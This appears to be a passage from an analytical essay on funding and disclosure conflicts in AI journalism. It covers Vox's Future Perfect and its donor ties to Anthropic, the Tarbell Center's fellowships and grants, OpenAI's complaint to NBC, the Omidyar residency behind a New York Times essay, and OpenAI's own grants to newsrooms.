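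The article did blame the incentives more than the company, and OpenAI got harsher treatment, which a suspicious reader could take as a sign of favoritism. But OpenAI had also threatened its former employees' shares. To find out whether the desk goes easier on Anthropic, someone would have to compare the desk's articles about several AI companies over several years, taking account of what each company had done.

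### Vox's disclosure rules

In an early version of its ethics page, Vox (2018), Vox said that staff with a conflict of interest would withdraw from the story, disclose the conflict or do both, "when editorially appropriate". The newer version no longer mentions withdrawing, but in it Vox promises more firmly to disclose when it writes about a company with which it has a "current grant funding or investment relationship". That wording predates the sale to Lupa and was still on the page in late July 2026, Vox (2026).

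Read literally, the promise does not cover McClave, because it applies only to relationships between Vox and the company in the article. Vox's grants come from the BEMC Foundation, and the investment in Anthropic is McClave's own, so neither is a relationship between Vox and Anthropic. The promise is also limited to "current" relationships, so a grant that ended last year would not count. Elsewhere on the page, Vox promises to disclose conflicts such as a "personal financial investment", but it leaves the decision to editors and seems to mean journalists' own money.

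The rule's purpose, according to the page, is to help readers understand Vox's financial relationships "in relation to our coverage". By that standard, the tie clearly counts, because someone reading about Anthropic would want to know that one of its early investors helps pay for the desk, even though the money passes through a foundation.

Future Perfect has gone further than the rule requires. In notes on some of its AI articles, it has disclosed that the BEMC Foundation helps fund the desk, that the foundation's main backer was an early investor in Anthropic, and that funders have no say in the content. But the desk could drop this practice more easily than a written promise, and it has lost several senior people and gained a new owner. Vox could fix this by extending the rule to companies in which its donors hold a large stake.

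### The deal with OpenAI

Vox's former parent company, Vox Media, also had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. On 29 May 2024, a week after Piper published the leaked OpenAI documents, Vox Media announced that it would license its journalism to OpenAI for use in ChatGPT. The two companies had presumably been negotiating while Piper was asking OpenAI about its treatment of former employees.

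Piper's stories are better evidence of independence than the Bankman-Fried messages, because this time a business partner still had money to offer. They show that Vox Media's executives either did not try to stop the reporting or tried and failed. They are weaker evidence that Piper would have resisted pressure, because she may not have known about the deal while she was reporting. Vox Media's union complained that the company had announced it without warning its journalists.

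A donor's stake in Anthropic and the parent company's contract with OpenAI do not cancel out, since each could discourage a different kind of criticism. The ethics page does not clearly cover the OpenAI deal either, because a licensing contract is neither a grant nor an investment. Vox has again done more than it promises there, by mentioning the deal in articles about OpenAI.

### How money chooses subjects

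There is no public evidence that Bankman-Fried or McClave ever told a Vox journalist what to write. Research on other newsrooms suggests that funders can influence journalism without giving such orders. *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019), by Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright, is based on interviews with journalists and funders in nonprofit international news. They found that foundations did not try to control content directly, but that grants gave journalists reasons to write longer articles on particular themes, outside the day's news, and to spend more time on work other than reporting. Interviews are a limited way to detect direct control, since few editors would admit to taking orders from a donor, but the finding about themes doesn't rely on anyone admitting to something improper.

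Bankman-Fried's grant to ProPublica shows how a donor can affect which subjects get covered. Pandemics were one of his main causes, and ProPublica planned to use his money to hire a team leader, an editor, three reporters, a data reporter and a developer to cover them. The Intercept also took his money to cover pandemics. Soave, who thought Bankman-Fried a charlatan, called ProPublica's pandemic reporting "well worth reading", and there is no sign that the donor influenced any of it. But he had helped to decide that the seven new jobs would go to pandemics rather than some other subject. When ProPublica gave up the grant, it said it would continue the work with other money.

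Future Perfect's grants vary in how narrowly they define the subject to be covered. Rockefeller's was broad, while Bankman-Fried's was for a single theme. In December 2025 Vox launched The Case for Growth, a series on economic growth funded by the philanthropy of John Arnold, a billionaire former energy trader. Its theme is close to the one Bankman-Fried had planned to fund.

This time the objection came from the left. In *How Vox’s new Silicon Valley-funded ‘Abundance’ vertical aligns*, published by Radio Free, Adam Johnson pointed out that Arnold had joined Meta's board in 2024. Arnold has said he thinks the company wanted his expertise in energy because AI data centres use so much power. The series argues for building more, including more energy sources, and Johnson thought its articles on AI read like publicity for the industry. He credited Vox with naming the funder at the end of every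 article, but said it should also tell readers what Arnold and Meta stood to gain. The notes about the BEMC Foundation already meet that standard, since they mention Anthropic.

Johnson also wrote that enthusiasm for markets had been part of Vox since its founding. If so, Arnold could simply pay for more coverage reflecting what some Vox writers already believed, without changing anyone's mind. The same may be true of McClave and AI safety. Future Perfect's Bryan Walsh wrote for the growth series about how AI could speed up scientific research. Vox was therefore running donor-funded articles about both the promise and the dangers of AI.

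## Paying for AI reporters in other newsrooms: the Tarbell dispute

Future Perfect's donors gave money to Vox, which chose its own writers. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that began work in 2022, selects, trains and pays reporters itself, and places them in other organisations' newsrooms. Its critics say newsrooms are accepting free labour and tilting their coverage towards the donors' view of AI.

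### The fellowship

The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes a one-year programme. Applicants take a work test and an interview with Tarbell before any newsroom interviews them. Fellows study AI and journalism full time for about three months, mostly online, then work as reporters in a host newsroom from September to May, with a possible second year. Tarbell offers salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and city. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years' experience, get $115,000 to $135,000.

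Newsrooms that have hosted fellows include Time, Bloomberg, NBC News, CBS News, the Guardian, the Verge and the Los Angeles Times. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

Fellows answer to the editors of the newsrooms where they work. Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, says the organization never directs coverage, assignments or angles, and that a strict firewall separates its funding from what fellows write. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and the Verge's parent company also said the hosts' editors were in charge, though none would discuss it on the record.

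These rules apply after a fellow arrives, but Tarbell has more influence before that, when it picks the candidates and teaches them about AI. It says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But people disagree about what understanding AI involves. Depending on their own views, assessors might think an applicant is badly informed for dismissing the risk of human extinction or for fearing it. Host newsrooms can turn candidates down, which is a real check, but they choose from people Tarbell has already approved.

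Tarbell's leaders come from both journalism and AI safety. According to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a fundraising page, Crosson founded Tarbell after taking part in Charity Entrepreneurship, a nonprofit incubator. Tarbell's operations director used to run the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and its partnerships director spent more than two decades at Bloomberg.

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

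In late 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had quietly made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. One of the nonprofits in the story, the Future of Life Institute, warns about the dangers of AI and had given money to Tarbell.

According to Tani's (2025) Semafor report, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the story's funding, not its content. NBC then quietly added a note to the article about the connection.

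Crosson told Semafor it was "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Naina Bajekal, the communications director of Coefficient Giving, Tarbell's largest donor, said the grantmaker had no involvement in coverage decisions. She called its belief that AI has great potential but could pose unprecedented risks "a common-sense view". Like Matthews, Bajekal went from a newsroom to Coefficient Giving. She used to be executive editor of Time, which has hosted four fellows.

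Crosson had a point, because the story's validity depended on whether OpenAI had made the legal threats. But OpenAI was right that the connection mattered. NBC was reporting on a dispute between a company and its critics, and one of those critics had given money to the organisation paying the reporter. Readers needed to know that even if every word was accurate. Disclosing it in one sentence of the first version would have solved the problem and denied OpenAI an easy complaint.

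Tani disclosed that Semafor had taken on a Tarbell fellow earlier in 2025, then ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. He thought fellows had produced scoops, including stories critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but he still advised editors to think twice before accepting reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view on the subject. He had also asked a specialist in nonprofit media ethics for an opinion, but the specialist declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

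### Who pays Tarbell

Tarbell received almost $26 million from 2022 to 2026, according to a public database of AI safety grants run by Manifund, a charitable funding site.

| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1% |
| Seven others | $39,193 | under 1% |

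civictech.guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* names several donors missing from the list, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, but gives no amounts. Coefficient Giving's true share may therefore be a little lower. The Future of Life Institute gave its money in 2024, and its share was probably larger when NBC published, because some of the other grants came later.

NBC's note named the Future of Life Institute, which makes sense because the institute was part of that story. But the institute's $150,000 would pay at most two fellows for a year at today's salaries. Tarbell could carry on without that money, but it could hardly stay at its present size without Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving therefore matters far more to a reader wondering why a newsroom has an extra AI reporter.

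The source of the money also matters for stories about OpenAI. Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, invested in the first funding round of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also helped to found the Future of Life Institute, led that round. About 97 per cent of the money in the database comes from Tallinn or Coefficient Giving. A fuller note on the NBC article would have mentioned these investments too.

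Tarbell says it publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000, and it asks host newsrooms to disclose its support. But a reader who sees only Tarbell's name has to look up who funds it and what those funders own, whereas Vox mentions Anthropic directly in the notes on its own donor.

### What the fellows write

The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. The fellows also wrote about chatbots that might encourage self-harm, deepfakes, biased models, cheating and the energy used by data centres. The Examiner took this as a sign that the donors' concerns were reaching the news.

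The review did not compare these articles with other reporters' work on AI at the same outlets, so it cannot show that the money changed the coverage. Many technology reporters without grants write about deepfakes and data centres. Several of the subjects also match the donors' interests poorly, since critics accuse effective altruists of neglecting present harms such as bias and energy use. The Examiner acknowledged that some stories were positive, such as one in the South China Morning Post about a Chinese company that had made its research more efficient with AI.

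Its point about jobs was better. NBC announced large layoffs in October 2025, a month after taking on a fellow whose salary it did not have to pay. Outside money can protect AI reporting while a newsroom cuts coverage of other subjects, even if no donor speaks to an editor.

Several Tarbell fellows had interviewed Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. He recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell. In comments reproduced by Manifund, he wrote that fellows were often less experienced than other journalists but had read the research, made fewer errors and asked critical questions about its limits. He added that he didn't mean they shared his opinions. His comments are some evidence of the fellows' quality, though he is a donor who works in AI safety and is hardly neutral. An editor could, however, check whether a reporter had read a paper.

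The same database lists Hobbhahn's donation and several other small ones to Tarbell under "Advocacy", and one of Tallinn's larger grants under "Training pipelines". Tarbell didn't assign these labels, and they prove nothing about any article. But they suggest that people who fund AI safety see reporting on AI as one way to advance their cause, which is a reason for host newsrooms to be strict about disclosure.

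Tarbell also publishes its own newsletter, Transformer, where the case for calling its work advocacy is stronger. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* acknowledges that the newsletter has some core views about AI, promises a range of opinions beyond them, and names Coefficient Giving as its main funder. In November 2026, Transformer's editor called for Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, to resign. Transformer's readers can see whose publication they are reading, while people reading Tarbell-funded reporters at NBC or Time are relying on another organisation's name.

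The Examiner returned to the subject in September 2026 with *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, in which Crozier (2026) wrote that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations that warn about AI's possible harms. Tarbell's two largest donors do have ties to Anthropic. But Moskovitz's grantmaker and Tallinn were both paying for work on AI safety years before Anthropic existed, and their worry about AI probably explains both the grants and the investments. It is harder to argue that they fund journalism to raise the value of their shares, though they could still profit if reporting damaged Anthropic's rivals.

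### The NPR grants

In October 2026 Tarbell started funding whole newsrooms and programmes. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that Tarbell had pledged to spend $10 million by the end of 2027, and described the organisation as "close to the AI safety movement". *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that Tarbell's earlier grants had ranged from $1,000 to $20,000 and totalled about $400,000 over four years. Most of the new grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, and a few projects could get several million dollars.

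The first two grants funded work at NPR, the American public radio network. Its Power and Influence team received $250,000 to cover how AI intersects with politics and money. *Machine Gods*, a video podcast by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose in partnership with NPR, received $480,000.

This is closer to the Future Perfect model, because the newsroom chooses its own staff. But Tarbell now publishes a list of subjects it wants covered, including accountability reporting on leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI policy, incidents, explainers, China and jobs (Roush 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The list also includes AI's potential to transform society, so it isn't limited to bad news. Recipients make all editorial decisions, but they have a reason to propose projects on the list. Researchers found a similar effect with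 foundation grants for international news.

Lobbying will be the hardest subject to cover fairly with this money. AI companies and their allies are fighting over regulation in Washington and the states, and Tarbell's donors have a side in that fight. Coefficient Giving's predecessor paid for a group that placed AI policy fellows in Senate offices. If the NPR team investigates pro-regulation groups as readily as OpenAI's lobbyists, that would be good evidence that the firewall works.

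Newton has a closer tie to the subject than Tarbell's donors do. At the top of *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic. He had also worked with Tarbell through his newsletter, Platformer, and Roose told Semafor that Tarbell had not interfered in editorial decisions. Newton's disclosure is short, specific and prominent. For an episode of *Machine Gods* about Anthropic, a good disclosure would add that the show has a grant from Tarbell, which gets most of its money from a grantmaker backed by an early Anthropic investor.

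Newsrooms and media ventures can apply for the current round of grants until 11 December 2026.

### Jasmine Sun and the Omidyar residency

A dispute in November 2026 concerned a different funder, Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar. It pays freelance journalists to spend six months reporting on technology. In January 2026 Omidyar Network (2026) announced nine residents, including Jasmine Sun, who writes a newsletter about AI and Silicon Valley. It said they would keep "full editorial control" of their work. A listing for applicants, *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, described a $50,000 package of $8,000 a month plus $2,000 for travel.

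Omidyar Network had also bought just under 50,000 shares in Anthropic from the bankrupt exchange FTX (Omidyar Network, 2024), for $1.5 million according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. Omidyar Network's chief executive praised Anthropic's "commitment to transparency, accountability, and safety", and the organisation hoped that investors who shared the company's mission would help protect it.

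On 17 November the New York Times announced that it had hired Sun to write about AI for its opinion section. The next day, as Anthropic priced its shares for its stock market debut, the paper published her essay on what the company's employees believe about AI safety. Critics objected that the essay did not mention the residency. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) covered the dispute in *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026) and noted that there was no direct evidence of any investor interfering with the essay.

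Some critics also faulted Tarbell, which had given Sun a grant. Crosson replied that the grant was for an August story about data centres, which disclosed the funding, and that Tarbell had not funded the Times essay. This answers the criticism fairly well, since a grant for one finished article is a weak reason to add a disclosure to every later one.

The Omidyar tie is more awkward. Omidyar Network paid for six months of Sun's work through a residency that apparently ended only a few months before the essay, and her assigned subject was the communities and values behind the AI industry. The essay was about the values of people at Anthropic, whose shares Omidyar Network had bought because it trusted those values. Still, the residency has supported many writers who criticize the industry, including Brian Merchant, who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites. Nothing suggests that Sun wrote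 anything to please a funder. But the Times could easily have added a sentence about the residency, and readers had more reason than usual to want one on the day Anthropic was selling shares to the public.

### OpenAI's own grants

OpenAI objected to the money behind NBC's story but has itself given American newsrooms $25 million, nearly as much as the database lists for Tarbell. Richard Tofel, a former president of ProPublica, urged caution about that money in October 2026.

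Much of the money goes through intermediaries. In July 2026 OpenAI promised the American Journalism Project, which supports nonprofit local newsrooms, another $5 million plus $3 million in credits for its technology over two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). In September it promised $10 million, half of it in credits, to the Lenfest Institute's AI fellowships for local news, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026). Credits make up $8 million of the combined $18 million. They cost OpenAI less than cash and lead newsrooms to rely on its products.

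These grants mostly help newsrooms use AI, whereas Tarbell pays for reporting about it. The American Journalism Project's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* (2026) says its grant will pay for experiments and product development. A tool that helps a local paper search council minutes does not give the paper a new AI reporter or a list of subjects to cover, so OpenAI has less influence than Tarbell over what readers learn about AI. But a newsroom may become reluctant to investigate a company that pays for its software. That would be harder to detect, because nobody can review the articles it chose not to write.

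Axios has a more direct arrangement with OpenAI, which is paying for 13 of its local newsletters in a three-year deal, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is funding 13 Axios local newsletters in a three-year deal*. An Axios reporter in Colorado used ChatGPT to draft a request for public records about AI in policing, then noticed that three files were missing from the reply and used it to draft a follow-up. The money and the tool both seem to have helped produce useful local reporting. OpenAI's Tom Rubin told Axios that its deals with local news companies were driven by its mission rather than commercial need. Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei was blunter in CJR's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026), saying "you say yes" if someone offers a fair price for your content.

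The American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* says that journalism paid for by philanthropy must protect its independence, "both real and perceived". A local newsroom funded by OpenAI should therefore disclose the grant in any story about the company, keep the people who negotiate with OpenAI away from those stories, and make sure it could afford to lose the money. OpenAI has little reason to object to the disclosure, since it complained to NBC about a similar tie.
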